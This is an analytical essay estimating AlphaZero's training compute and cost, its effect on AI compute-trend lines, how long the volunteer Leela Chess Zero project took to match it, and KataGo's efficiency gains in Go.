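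This convention favours chips like the first-generation TPU, which gained much of its speed by using less precise numbers. An 8-bit multiplication needs less circuitry than a 32-bit one, yet each counts as one operation. AlphaZero's 10²² operations were therefore easier to provide than 10²² 32-bit operations would have been.

Utilisation explains only a small part of the hundredfold difference. Assuming 33%, as OpenAI usually did for GPUs, gives 4.9 × 10²¹ operations, a third of the total at peak speed. OpenAI and Epoch AI both count a multiplication and the addition after it as two operations, so the counting method doesn't explain why their figures differ.

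Whether an estimate covers only chess or also shogi and Go has a larger effect. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and "AlphaZero" can mean one network or all three. Including the longer Go run reported in *Science* makes a particularly big difference. At the chip speed calculated above for Go, 5,000 chips running for 13 days would have performed 3.7 × 10²³ operations. This figure is supported by the run's 140 million games, because it implies that they averaged about 200 moves, a normal length for Go.

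| What the count includes | Operations |
|---|---|
| Chess, update compute only | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaZero as listed by Epoch AI | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| Chess with self-play, at 33% utilisation | 4.9 × 10²¹ |
| Chess with self-play, as calculated above | 9.7 × 10²¹ |
| Chess with self-play, at peak speed | 1.5 × 10²² |
| All three games, with the preprint's Go run | 5.8 × 10²² |
| All three games, with the Go run in *Science* | 3.8 × 10²³ |

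These are all defensible descriptions of "AlphaZero's training compute" except perhaps Epoch AI's, and the highest is almost 15,000 times the lowest.

Even the highest published estimate leaves out any trial runs DeepMind made while choosing its settings. Epoch AI recommends excluding such runs, partly because developers seldom report them.

### What it does to the trend lines

AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero were at the end of OpenAI's chart, where single points have the most influence on a fitted line. A ninetyfold difference in one entry can therefore matter there, though it might not matter much among thousands of models.

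OpenAI found that the computation in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. A 300,000-fold increase over the five years between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero works out to a doubling about every 3.3 months. If only the computation used to update AlphaGo Zero's network were counted, the increase would be about 1,300-fold, or a doubling every 5.9 months.

OpenAI's trend has support besides AlphaGo Zero. Growth from AlexNet to Google's translation system of September 2016, which is on the chart at 79 petaflop/s-days, also gives a doubling about every 3.5 months. The 79 figure is also shaky, because OpenAI estimated the computing for a smaller version from its training time, then multiplied by about 32 to allow for the larger amount of data behind the final system.

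The same high value for AlphaGo Zero later made growth look slow. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who found that GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero, released two and a half years earlier, and concluded that growth had stalled. By Epoch AI's current figures, the ratio is almost 480, which would mean a doubling every three and a half months. Counting self-play therefore gives very fast growth until 2017 and then a near standstill, while leaving it out moves much of the growth to the years after 2017.

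Sevilla and colleagues dealt with the problem by separating the largest systems from the rest. Across their set of 123 notable systems, computation doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Among the unusually large systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, it doubled about every ten months. They argue that OpenAI's faster trend came from mixing the two groups during the years when the second one appeared, though they aren't confident that the division is real.

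AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero stood out even among the large systems. When Sevilla and colleagues looked only at systems that had set a record for computation, they left these two out of their main fit. Including them slowed the trend from a doubling every 7.5 months to one every 8.5 months according to their table, or one every year according to their text. Without them, the trend line explained 93% of the variation instead of 66%. Leaving them out was a reasonable way to keep two unusual projects from distorting the trend, but it isn't evidence that their totals were wrong. DeepMind may have used far more computation on Go than anyone was then using on other problems.

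Later estimates are closer to the slower trend. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a web page about the paper, now directs readers to an estimate of four- to fivefold growth a year for the leading models, or a doubling every five to six months.

### AlphaZero beside later systems

With self-play included, AlphaZero's chess run was exceptionally large for 2017. Its 10²² operations would exceed every earlier entry in Epoch AI's table, the highest being Google's translation system at 6.6 × 10²¹. No later entry reaches 10²² until Nvidia's Megatron-LM language models in September 2019. AlphaGo Zero would rank higher still if its self-play were also counted.

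The largest training runs since then have used far more computation. GPT-3, at 3.1 × 10²³ operations, took about 30 times as much as AlphaZero's chess training, and GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 2,000 times as much. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took 50,000 times as much, at 5 × 10²⁶. With Epoch AI's own figure for AlphaZero, the ratio for Grok 4 would be 4.5 million.

Epoch AI describes Grok 4 as the largest training run it knows of, and estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Extrapolating that growth by a year would put the largest runs of mid-2026 at around 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations, about 250,000 times as many as AlphaZero's chess training.

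## What did the run cost, and what does that figure leave out?

Neither AlphaZero paper gives a cost, and Google never sold first-generation TPUs. It kept them mostly for its own services and research, as TOP500's *TPUs Go Public on Google Cloud* notes. Every dollar figure for the run is therefore based on the price of some other product. The nine hours of chess training would cost about $300,000 with rented chips, $15 million with purchased chips, or $5,000 counting only the wear on purchased chips during the run.

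### Renting the chips

In February 2018, two months after the preprint, Google began renting TPUs to the public for $6.50 an hour. At that price, AlphaZero's 45,000 TPU-hours of self-play come to $292,500, and the 20,000 TPU-hours it used before passing Stockfish come to $130,000.

But the rented device was newer and faster. AnandTech's *Google Announces Cloud TPU v2 Beta Availability for Google Cloud Platform* (2018) identifies it as a second-generation TPU, and Google's description, quoted in AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units* (2018), shows that the price was for a whole four-chip board. The $292,500 figure therefore assumes that a whole board replaces each of AlphaZero's self-play chips. Replacing each old chip with one new chip would cut the bill to about $73,000, but that is too low, because the old chips averaged about 60 trillion operations a second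 in self-play and a new one can't exceed 45 trillion.

It is better to estimate the cost from the number of operations, 9.7 × 10²¹. At 65% utilisation, which AlphaZero's own chips seem to have reached, the boards would need about 23,000 hours to perform them, which would cost $150,000. At 33% utilisation the cost would be back at about $295,000, and at full rated speed it would be $97,000.

The chips that adjusted the weights were second-generation TPUs, so they need no stand-in. If there were 16 boards, nine hours on them cost $936.

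Rental prices also change. By July 2020, Google Cloud charged $4.50 an hour for the same device, or $1.35 for a "preemptible" one, which Google could take back at any time. Preemptible machines would suit self-play well, since only an unfinished game would be lost if Google took one back.

### Buying the chips

Silver and colleagues compared the first-generation TPU to Nvidia's Titan V, which had a list price of $2,999 according to bit-tech's *Nvidia announces $2,999 Titan V graphics card* (2017). Five thousand Titan Vs would have cost $15 million, not counting the computers to put them in. The Tesla V100 had nearly the same performance but cost $7,000 more per card, according to Notebookcheck (2017), which would have raised the total to $50 million.

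Most of the $15 million goes toward finishing quickly. A hundred Titan Vs, at a total of $300,000, could have played the same games in 19 days. Finishing in nine hours takes 5,000 cards, and the buyer still has them, nearly new, at the end.

Accountants deal with this by amortising, which means spreading the purchase price over the equipment's working life. AI Impacts assumes that a TPU lasts about three years, or 26,280 hours. Nine hours is 0.034% of that, so the run's share of the $15 million is about $5,100. The run used up the equivalent of 1.7 cards' working lives. These figures assume that the cards are busy around the clock for three years. If they were idle half the time, each hour of use would cost twice as much.

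Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) instead estimates the cost of the final training runs of 124 systems from their training compute and GPU performance per dollar. It warns that the true costs could be several times larger or smaller. For AlphaZero, a Titan V that matched the speed of a self-play chip for three years would perform 5.7 × 10²¹ operations for $2,999, which again makes the run cost about $5,100. This result depends heavily on the operation count, and using the 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations that Epoch AI lists for AlphaZero would reduce it to about $60.

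| How the self-play chips are priced | Cost of the chess run |
|---|---|
| Renting one board per chip, 2018 price | $292,500 |
| Renting boards for the same operations, 2018 price | $150,000 |
| The same, 2020 price | $104,000 |
| The same, 2020 preemptible price | $31,000 |
| Buying 5,000 Titan V cards | $15 million |
| Buying 5,000 Tesla V100 cards | $50 million |
| Nine hours of the Titan Vs' three-year life | $5,100 |
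| Nine hours of the V100s' three-year life | $17,000 |

The rental price suits an outsider who wants to repeat the run once. It covers electricity, buildings, idle machines and Google's profit as well as the chips. The purchase price measures how much hardware an organisation had to own to get a result this quickly, and the amortised cost comes closest to what the run cost Google in hardware. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) guesses that computing cost Google about a tenth of what it charged the public, which would make the chess run about $29,000, but gives no source for the ratio.

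### Electricity

The electricity was cheap. Jouppi and colleagues at Google measured 384 watts for a busy server with four first-generation TPUs, and give its maximum design power as 861 watts. If AlphaZero ran on servers like these, it needed 1,250 of them, which would have drawn between 480 and 1,080 kilowatts. Cooling and other data-centre overheads add about 15%, based on Epoch AI's formula for 2017. The total over nine hours is 5,000 to 11,000 kilowatt-hours; an average American home uses roughly 10,000 in a year. At an assumed industrial price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill would have been between $350 and $780.

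The higher power figure agrees with a chart that DeepMind (2017) published when it introduced AlphaGo Zero. The chart gives about 10,000 watts for the 48 TPUs of an earlier version of AlphaGo. That is 208 watts per chip, close to the 215 watts you get by dividing 861 by four. Epoch AI's full formula starts from the power of the chip alone, at most 75 watts for this TPU, and adds 82% for the rest of the server, which gives about 7,100 kilowatt-hours. The 82% comes from a much later Nvidia server. In Google's server, the rest of the machine took a larger share of the power.

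Titan Vs would have used more energy. Wccftech's *NVIDIA TITAN V Volta GPU and HBM2 Memory Powered Graphics Card Announced* lists the card at 250 watts, so 5,000 of them could have used 11,250 kilowatt-hours in nine hours, not counting servers or cooling.

### Two figures of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero

The $35 million figure that people often find when they look up AlphaZero's cost is for AlphaGo Zero. There are two such figures, and they measure different things.

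One estimate comes from Dan Huang's March 2018 blog post *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* DeepMind hadn't said how many machines played AlphaGo Zero's training games, so Huang estimated the number from the games themselves. In the shorter of the two runs, the program played 4.9 million games in 72 hours, taking 0.4 seconds per move. At that speed, one machine could make 648,000 moves in 72 hours. Huang assumed an average of 211 moves per game, or 1.03 billion moves in all, which would require 1,595 machines. With four TPUs per machine, that is 6,380 TPUs. Running them for 72 hours at $6.50 per TPU per hour comes to just under $3 million.

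Huang put the cost of the 40-day run, with its 29 million games, at $35.4 million, after doubling the time per move to allow for the deeper network. The post presents this as the cost of repeating the paper's experiments, but it covers only the 40-day run. Both runs together would cost $38.3 million.

Huang's method is sound, but the assumption of four TPUs per machine is probably wrong. DeepMind used a machine with four TPUs for matches, and nothing in the reported speeds suggests that each training game used four chips. In the AlphaZero preprint, Silver and colleagues give 200 milliseconds for 800 simulations in Go, with a network about the size of the one in AlphaGo Zero's shorter run. At that speed, AlphaGo Zero's 1,600 simulations per move would take exactly 0.4 seconds. AlphaZero seems to have played one game per chip, so AlphaGo Zero probably did too.

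In that case the shorter run needed about 1,600 TPUs. *AlphaGo Zero*, an online analysis named after the program, puts the number at 2,000. The two figures would agree if the chips were busy 80% of the time. Huang's cost estimates would then fall to about $750,000 and $8.8 million. Even these are probably too high, because Huang also used the price of a four-chip board for each chip.

The other $35 million comes from Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Carey quotes a press report in which Hassabis says AlphaGo Zero trained on hardware that cost "as much as $35 million". The report adds that other DeepMind projects used the same hardware. Hassabis's figure is a purchase price, so it would have stayed the same if the 40-day run had lasted 80 days, while Huang's would have doubled. The match between the two figures is a coincidence and doesn't make either more credible.

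Nature's *Self-taught AI is best yet at strategy game Go* reports Hassabis's estimate of $25 million for the hardware but applies it to four TPUs, which would be more than $6 million per chip. Presumably Hassabis meant the machines that trained the program, and the article confused them with the one that played its matches.

These figures allow a rough check on AlphaZero's cost. If about 2,000 TPUs with their servers cost $25 million to $35 million, that is $12,500 to $17,500 per TPU. At that price, AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs would have cost $63 million to $88 million, and nine hours of use over a three-year life would account for $21,000 to $30,000 of that. This is more than the Titan V estimate, which leaves out the servers, and close to the $29,000 from Carey's ratio. Neither number is firm, but a hardware cost to Google in the low tens of thousands of dollars seems reasonable.

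The figure also leaves out the other work a company could have done with its own chips during the run. Hassabis said that DeepMind stopped training AlphaGo Zero before finding the program's limit because it needed the computers for something else.

### Costs outside the final run

In February 2025, Hassabis said reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its AI system for under $6 million were misleading. He said DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost" (Fortune, 2025). The same objection applies to all the AlphaZero figures above, which cover a single successful chess run.

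The largest documented omission is the training for the other games. The table assumes that all 5,000 self-play chips ran throughout.

| Run | Self-play TPU-hours | At $6.50 per TPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 45,000 | $0.3 million |
| Shogi | 60,000 | $0.4 million |
| Go, as reported in the preprint | 170,000 | $1.1 million |
| Go, as reported in *Science* | 1,560,000 | $10.1 million |

If the two Go entries are separate runs, as they appear to be, chess accounts for only 2.5% of the chip time. A figure for chess alone can reasonably leave out the rest, but the evidence for DeepMind's main claim, that one algorithm could master all three games, took about 40 times as much chip time as the chess run.

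DeepMind also repeated AlphaZero's training, since the *Science* paper mentions independent runs, and each full repetition in chess would have taken another 45,000 TPU-hours. In the preprint, Silver and colleagues write that they tried a simpler way of encoding moves in chess and shogi, with which AlphaZero trained slightly more slowly and ended up almost as strong. They also write that training worked with many reasonable ways of representing the board and the moves, which suggests further experiments, but they don't say how many there were or how long they took. Neither paper mentions a failed run, and there may have been none at full scale, but it would be surprising if a new program had worked the first time.

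DeepMind had tuned AlphaGo Zero's settings with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. It avoided some trial and error by reusing those settings for AlphaZero, changing only the learning rate schedule and the amount of random noise that makes the search explore. DeepMind mentions the reuse in both papers but doesn't give the cost of the tuning in either. Reusing the settings cost DeepMind nothing extra, but a team without them would have had to find its own. Carey puts AlphaGo Zero's final run at about $3 million and the whole project at $3 million to $10 million, so the experiments beforehand might have cost anywhere from almost nothing to about twice as much as the run. That range is a guess, and nothing in the papers narrows it.

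Testing AlphaZero took a lot of chip time. The rating games that produced the four-hour figure allowed only one second per move, so even 10,000 games of 120 plies between versions of AlphaZero would have needed only about 1,300 TPU-hours. In the 1,000-game match against Stockfish for *Science*, AlphaZero had three hours per game on four TPUs. If it used all of that time, the match took 12,000 TPU-hours, more than a quarter of what training took. Silver and colleagues also played matches from set openings, against a newer Stockfish, and against a version of Stockfish with a strong opening book. Four matches as long as the main one would have used more chip time than training.

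The rental estimates also leave out the cost of staff. The papers have 13 authors, and the *Science* paper says that DeepMind and Alphabet funded the research, but not how much they spent or how long it took. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports from DeepMind's accounts that the company spent £104.7 million ($137 million) in a year on staff and related costs, including travel and office equipment. That is about $375,000 a day, more than the highest rental estimate for the chess run. Only a small part of that spending went to AlphaZero, but if the 13 authors had each spent half a year on the project, at an assumed $200,000 a year, their time would have cost $1.3 million.

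## How long did Leela Chess Zero need to match AlphaZero?

Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project to repeat AlphaZero's chess training, probably matched AlphaZero in the first half of 2019, about a year after Leela's first public training games. The two programs never played each other, so the date depends on how their strength is compared, and other comparisons put it anywhere from mid-2018 to 2020.

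Slow hardware only partly explains that year. By late August 2018, volunteers had played more games with a network of AlphaZero's size than AlphaZero played in its nine hours of training. The developers then dropped that network and started again from random weights.

### Why the project needed volunteers

DeepMind described AlphaZero in its papers but released neither the program nor the trained weights. Anyone who wanted their own AlphaZero had to write the code and then generate the training games.

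The size of the second job was already clear from AlphaGo Zero. On 20 October 2017, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto wrote in *Zero performance*, a post to the Computer-go mailing list, that he had rebuilt AlphaGo Zero's 40-block network and timed it on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, one of the best consumer graphics cards of the day. The card took 93 seconds to run 2,000 batches of eight positions. AlphaGo Zero used 1,600 simulations for each self-play move, or 200 such batches, so each move would take the card 9.3 seconds, compared with the 0.4 seconds DeepMind had reported.

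At 200 moves a game, the card would have needed about 1,700 years to play the 29 million games of AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Pascutto wanted to share the work among volunteers, but he expected perhaps 10 of them, or 80 with a lot of luck. Ten volunteers would need about 170 years, and 80 would need about 20. He hoped somebody on the list would point out a factor of at least 100 that he had overlooked.

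He hadn't, but the comparison with 0.4 seconds makes his card look worse than it was, because DeepMind's figure seems to be for a network half as deep. His measurement works out to 5.8 trillion operations a second, about a tenth of what each TPU achieved in AlphaZero's chess games.

Another member of the list, Álvaro Begué, suggested a network with half the blocks and half the filters, which would need an eighth of the computation. Pascutto added that 400 simulations a move might be enough, instead of 1,600. Together these changes would cut the work by a factor of 32, to a little over 50 years on one card or eight months on 80. Pascutto also noted that the games of a small network could later train a bigger one, so starting small would not waste any work.

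AlphaZero's chess run was smaller than AlphaGo Zero's run, but it would still have taken a GTX 1080 Ti about 50 years at the speed Pascutto measured. Estimates from December 2017 in *Google's AlphaGo team has been working on chess*, a thread on the chess programming forum TalkChess, range from 14,090 years on one core of an Intel Xeon processor, through 180 years on a whole Xeon, to 10 years on one of Nvidia's then-new Volta GPUs. DeepMind's later comparison with the Titan V, a Volta card, implies five years, half the forum's Volta estimate.

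Only the training games needed many people's computers. The games don't depend on each other, so thousands of computers can play them separately. Adjusting the weights is harder to divide but takes much less computing. At the speed Pascutto measured, a single GTX 1080 Ti could have done all of AlphaZero's weight updates in about 52 days.

### From Go to chess

Pascutto released Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, five days after his post. More than 500 computers were usually connected to its server, far more than he had hoped. Even so, according to Jane Street's *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the project took more than a year to reach the top level.

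Gary Linscott, a Stockfish developer, adapted Leela Zero for chess. He had already built Fishtest, the system Stockfish's developers use to test changes to the engine. In an interview with ChessBase (2018), Linscott said that he and a co-worker had first tried a small version of AlphaZero on their own, but couldn't generate nearly enough games. He then took another programmer's chess version of Leela Zero, which didn't work, fixed it, and wrote the software to distribute the work.

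Volunteers run a program called the client. As the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* explains, the client downloads the latest network, plays games with it and uploads them to the project's server. Once enough games have arrived, a central machine uses them to train a new network, which the server distributes. Donors also provided the training machine.

In the autumn of 2018, Leela Chess Zero trained on batches of 32,000 games, according to the project's *Lc0 training* (2018). AlphaZero's 5,000 TPUs produced that many games in about 24 seconds.

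The volunteers' hardware varied widely. Some used ordinary processors, and Linscott estimated that it took about 40 processor cores to run the network as fast as one GTX 1080 Ti. A forum appeal on Lichess, a free chess website, explained how people could contribute without using their own computers, either through Google Cloud or with a free Tesla K80 on Google's Colaboratory service. Each K80 chip did roughly a twenty-fifth of a TPU's work.

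### The training runs

Linscott announced the project on 9 January 2018. The next day, in TalkChess' *Announcing lczero* (2018), he posted a training game in which White blundered into checkmate on move eight. Public training wasn't ready yet because he was still fixing bugs.

Volunteers began generating games at the end of February. They had generated more than 4.6 million by the time Leela played an exhibition match against the grandmaster Andrew Tang in April, according to Lystad's *GM Andrew Tang vs Leela Chess Zero*. On 26 April, Linscott told ChessBase the total was 8.2 million. He compared this with AlphaZero's 44 million and said he wouldn't be surprised if Leela needed more than that.

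Those early games took less computing than AlphaZero's because the network was smaller. It had 10 blocks of 128 filters, while AlphaZero's had about 20 blocks of 256. Leela Chess Zero's *What are networks and runs?* says that the computing a network needs grows with the number of blocks and with the square of the number of filters. By that rule, each evaluation took about an eighth of the arithmetic of AlphaZero's, so 8.2 million games took about as much computing as a million games with a network of AlphaZero's size.

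The first full-size run, test10, began from random weights in late June 2018. In TalkChess' *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?* (2018), one member estimated that test10's games took about 15 times as long as those of the previous network, a small 6-block test. He expected test10 to need several weeks to overtake the earlier networks and several more to reach Stockfish's level. In July, another member in the thread had read that a donor was providing enough hardware for 600,000 games a day.

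Test10 ran from about the project's 15 millionth game to its 67 millionth, so volunteers played about 52 million games in nine weeks, or about 800,000 a day. At that rate, they passed AlphaZero's 44 million games around 20 August. The network had almost stopped improving by the end of the month, and the developers ended the run and began test20 on 30 August.

The table lists the first run and the later large ones. The last column applies the project's cost rule to the network sizes.

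| Run | Dates | Filters × blocks | Arithmetic per evaluation (AlphaZero = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First main run | From end of February 2018 | 128 × 10, later 192 × 15 | 0.13, later 0.4 |
| test10 | Late June to 30 August 2018 | 256 × 20 | 1 |
| test20 | 30 August to 16 November 2018 | 256 × 20 | 1 |
| test30 | From autumn 2018 into 2019 | 256 × 20 | 1 |
| test40 | 8 January to July 2019 | 256 × 20 | 1 |
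| test60 | From July 2019 | 320 × 24 | 1.9 |
| T80 | From 3 April 2022 | 512 × 15 | 3 |

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in January* (2019) dates the start of test40 to 8 January, while the project's post *What's going on with training!* (2019), written in June, dates it to mid-February. The January date must be right, because the earlier post already shows how the network's rating changed after an adjustment on 27 January.

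### What counts as a match?

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so nobody could test whether Leela had matched it by playing the two programs against each other. The nearest substitute is a match between Leela and Stockfish 8, the version that AlphaZero beat.

By that test, Leela was close within five months. On 11 July 2018 a TalkChess member wrote that network 482, from the first main run, looked "scary close" to Stockfish 8. He had played far fewer than 200 games, on his own computer and with his own time limits. AlphaZero and Stockfish ran on much more powerful hardware in DeepMind's matches, so his result is weak evidence of how Leela would have done under those conditions.

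Stronger evidence came around New Year. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela in December* (2019) reports a volunteer's spreadsheet that rated network 32406, from test30, above Stockfish 9 running on four cores. Stockfish 9 is newer than the Stockfish 8 used in DeepMind's second match, but Stockfish 8 ran on 44 cores in that match.

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) provides a fairer setting, with long games and, according to Linscott, a machine with about 40 cores. Leela met the then-current version of Stockfish there in two 100-game finals. It lost the first, in February 2019, by 50½–49½ and won the second, in May, by 53½–46½.

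AlphaZero scored 57.5% in its 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, a lead of about 52 Elo points. Leela's scores put it 3 points below Stockfish in February and 24 above it in May. Leela therefore matched AlphaZero if the Stockfish it faced was at least 55 points stronger than Stockfish 8 in February, or 28 points stronger in May. Stockfish had won the 2016 championship with version 8 and its developers had kept improving it, so both gains are likely and the smaller one very likely. The comparison is rough because the TCEC organisers chose the openings and Elo differences shrink when most games are draws.

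The network that won in May had also been trained with tablebases, which are databases of perfect play for endgames with up to seven pieces. Its trainers had used them to continue training a test40 network. AlphaZero didn't have this help, so the result shows how strong Leela was, but not how strong AlphaZero's method alone would have made it by then.

Differences in hardware also affect the comparison. In the 2018 TCEC season, Leela searched 22,000 positions a second from the starting position, according to a note on its wiki, while its developers had expected 26,000. DeepMind reported 80,000 for AlphaZero on four TPUs, apparently also from the starting position. At those speeds, Leela would have needed 3.6 times as long per move to search as many positions, and no published match seems to have made this adjustment. If Leela was still slower than AlphaZero in 2019, its results against Stockfish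 understate how good its networks were.

The latest date is from *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2022), which says that Leela passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. The paper's only source for this is *What is Lc0?*, a short introduction on the Leela Chess Zero website. In the March 2021 version, the developers write that their current networks have surpassed AlphaZero, but they give no date and no test. Leela probably was stronger by 2020, but the paper isn't independent evidence of when it passed AlphaZero.

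| Yardstick | Date | Months since public training began |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Stockfish 8 in one member's test | July 2018 | 4–5 |
| As many full-size games as AlphaZero | August 2018 | 6 |
| Rated above Stockfish 9 on four cores | About New Year 2019 | 10 |
| Loses to the current Stockfish by one point | February 2019 | 12 |
| Beats the current Stockfish by seven points | May 2019 | 15 |
| Passes AlphaZero's published strength, according to Haque and colleagues | 2020 | 22–34 |

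The February and May matches are the best evidence that Leela matched the network that beat Stockfish 8 in DeepMind's matches. The level in DeepMind's four-hour claim is easier to reach, because the network only had to surpass Stockfish 8 at one second per move. Leela may have done that in the second half of 2018, but no test under those conditions confirms it.

### Where the time went

At test10's average pace, the volunteers would have needed about eight weeks to play the 44 million full-size games that DeepMind played in nine hours. Their pace was about 140 times slower because they had less hardware. They spent the rest of the year learning to do the training properly.

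The project lost some of that time to bugs. In May 2018 the developers investigated sudden swings in the network's strength. Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) attributes the swings to oversampling, meaning that the trainer used the same positions too often. AlphaZero had used each position less than once on average.

Test10 seems to have had a related problem. According to an analysis on Leela Chess Zero's wiki, Test10's predictions of game results were overfitted almost from the start, so they were more accurate for games it had trained on than for new ones.

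Test10 also couldn't properly use the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, which matters because a game can end in a draw after 50 moves without either. A second bug sometimes gave the search a stored evaluation from a different sequence of moves. Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018) lists both as fixed for test20.

*Test40 update* (killrducky, 2019) describes two new bugs that appeared in Test40 in March 2019. The engine mishandled negative values of one kind of number in the network, which weakened some networks by 100 Elo points or more. Also, when a pawn could promote either by capturing or by moving straight ahead, the network gave almost all the probability to the capture. Leela then blundered because its search missed the opponent's option to push the pawn.

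The volunteers also had to guess settings that DeepMind hadn't published. Linscott told ChessBase that the preprint omitted a critical detail about the part of the network that chooses moves.

The guess that set the developers back the most was the value of Cpuct, which controls how readily the search tries moves it has barely explored. The preprint didn't give this value, so for test20 they used 5, the value from the original AlphaGo. They expected the network to overtake test10 in six or seven weeks, but suspended test20 after eleven weeks and later wrote that the high value "had never really worked". The run had also started badly, so Cpuct may not have been the only problem.

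The *Science* paper and its pseudocode supplied the missing settings in December 2018. Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) lists what the developers learned within a day or so. On Leela's scale, AlphaZero's Cpuct started at 2.5, half of test20's value, and grew during the search. AlphaZero treated untried moves as losses, while Leela had rated them about as good as the current position. AlphaZero also trained on positions from the last million games, twice as many as Leela had used.

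Leela had also kept some randomness in its choice of moves until the end of every training game, whereas AlphaZero stopped choosing moves at random after 30 plies. As a result, Leela's network learned to evaluate even simple endings as if blunders were likely. The developers thought this was the main reason for its poor endgames. In a practice match in April 2018, according to Lystad, Leela had failed to win the Lucena position, one of the first rook endings a serious player learns.

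After about ten days of experiments, the developers concluded that "AlphaZero parameters are good". They used several of these settings in test40, which began a month after the *Science* paper appeared. If DeepMind had published the settings with the preprint, the volunteers might have saved most of the eleven weeks they spent on test20 and part of the time they spent on test30.

The remaining time went to restarts and experiments, which were partly a matter of choice. The developers restarted after test10 because its network had stopped improving and the project's members voted for a reset. At the end of 2018, the strongest network was still from test10, and the project had made no real progress in strength for almost six months. Volunteers began to leave, but they came back after the developers stopped experimenting and concentrated on getting the best network they could out of test30.

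Even then, not all the volunteers' games went towards the strongest network. In December most of them were going to test35, a small network for checking a new design. In the first half of 2019 the project also ran a series of small experiments. It had judged four of them by June, and only the first beat the baseline.

By then the developers were no longer trying to copy AlphaZero exactly. When test60 began, crem's *End of era* (2019) listed several departures from DeepMind's design. For instance, the network predicted wins, draws and losses separately, and the search spent less time on obvious moves. Some of the apparent delay was therefore work on a different goal, building the best chess engine they could.

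### How much volunteer hardware was that?

If one Titan V matches one first-generation TPU, AlphaZero's self-play would take 45,000 Titan V-hours. That would keep about 10 Titan Vs running nonstop for six months (about 4,380 hours), or about 100 cards a tenth as fast, which was roughly the speed of the GTX 1080 Ti that Pascutto tested. A university department or a rich enthusiast could have afforded ten Titan Vs, which cost $30,000 without the computers to put them in.

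The volunteers had considerably more than that. If each game in test10 took as much computation as one of AlphaZero's, its 52 million games needed 53,000 Titan V-hours, or 1.1 × 10²² operations. Over nine weeks, that would keep about 35 Titan Vs, or 350 slower cards, running around the clock. Test10 alone therefore took about as much computation as AlphaZero's chess training, and every later run added to that total.

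A few people provided much of the hardware. In January 2019 the top contributor supplied 13.7 million games, and the top five together supplied 25 million. The top contributor would have needed 19 Titan V cards running nonstop to play that many games with full-size networks. But many of the project's games that month came from small test networks, and if all of this contributor's games did, two or three cards could have been enough. According to the project's blog posts, the number of contributors fell in late 2018 and then recovered, but the posts don't give figures.

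The total GPU time is also unknown, because the project counts games and the time for each game depends on the card that played it. Test10's games would have taken about 53,000 hours on Titan Vs, more than 500,000 on cards like Pascutto's, and about 1.3 million on K80 chips. Volunteers used many kinds of cards, so the real figure is probably somewhere in between. These estimates assume that Leela's games were as long as AlphaZero's and that every simulation needed a new network evaluation, although Leela stored and reused some evaluations.

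Even the number of games is a poor guide to how much computing the whole project took. Volunteers had played more than 2.5 billion games by June 2025, nearly 60 times as many as AlphaZero. But the networks ranged from 6 blocks of 64 filters to 15 blocks of 512, so one evaluation could take 160 times as much arithmetic as another. Chip time varied less, because small networks don't keep a GPU fully busy. Test10's network needed 53 times as much arithmetic per evaluation as the 6-block network, but the forum member who compared them found its games only 15 times slower.

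## Could the same strength be reached with less computation?

AlphaZero's strength in chess could almost certainly be reached with less computation, but the best evidence comes from Go. A Go program called KataGo overtook a close copy of AlphaZero with about a fiftieth of the computation. Part of that saving depends on features of Go, and one of KataGo's main techniques failed when a programmer tried it in chess. The rest of the saving suggests that AlphaZero's chess training could have used three to fourteen times less computation.

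### Repeating AlphaZero's training in Go

Facebook's ELF OpenGo was a close copy of AlphaZero. Tian, Ma and colleagues report in *ELF OpenGo* (2019) that its self-play ran for 16 days on 2,000 Nvidia V100 GPUs, which are about as fast as the Titan V, and produced some 20 million games. That is 768,000 GPU-hours, or 88 years on one GPU. They say its play became superhuman on the ninth day.

ELF OpenGo's best-known result, a 20–0 score against four of the world's top 30 professionals, came from a prototype running on a single V100 with up to 50 seconds a move. The team changed the prototype's code during training, so nobody can repeat that training. The network from the 16-day run was about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype.

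Some of those 16 days were probably unnecessary. Tian and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps at each of three learning rates but later saw that 250,000 at each might have been enough, which would have halved the run.

Facebook's researchers also compared AlphaZero's method with that of AlphaGo Zero, which tested each new network before letting it generate games. They trained a small network with each method for 12 hours, and the one trained with AlphaZero's method won all 100 games between them. Self-play ran more than five times as fast on their hardware without the wait for those tests, so AlphaZero had already removed one large inefficiency.

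KataGo, which David Wu wrote at the trading firm Jane Street, cut the computation much further. It passed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, and needed only 4.2 million games. ELF OpenGo took 74 GPU-years, about 50 times as much, to reach the network that its team finally chose. The ratio is roughly the same for the arithmetic done in self-play, so the saving doesn't come from better use of the GPUs alone. In three 400-game matches, one with equal simulations and two with equal time, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games.

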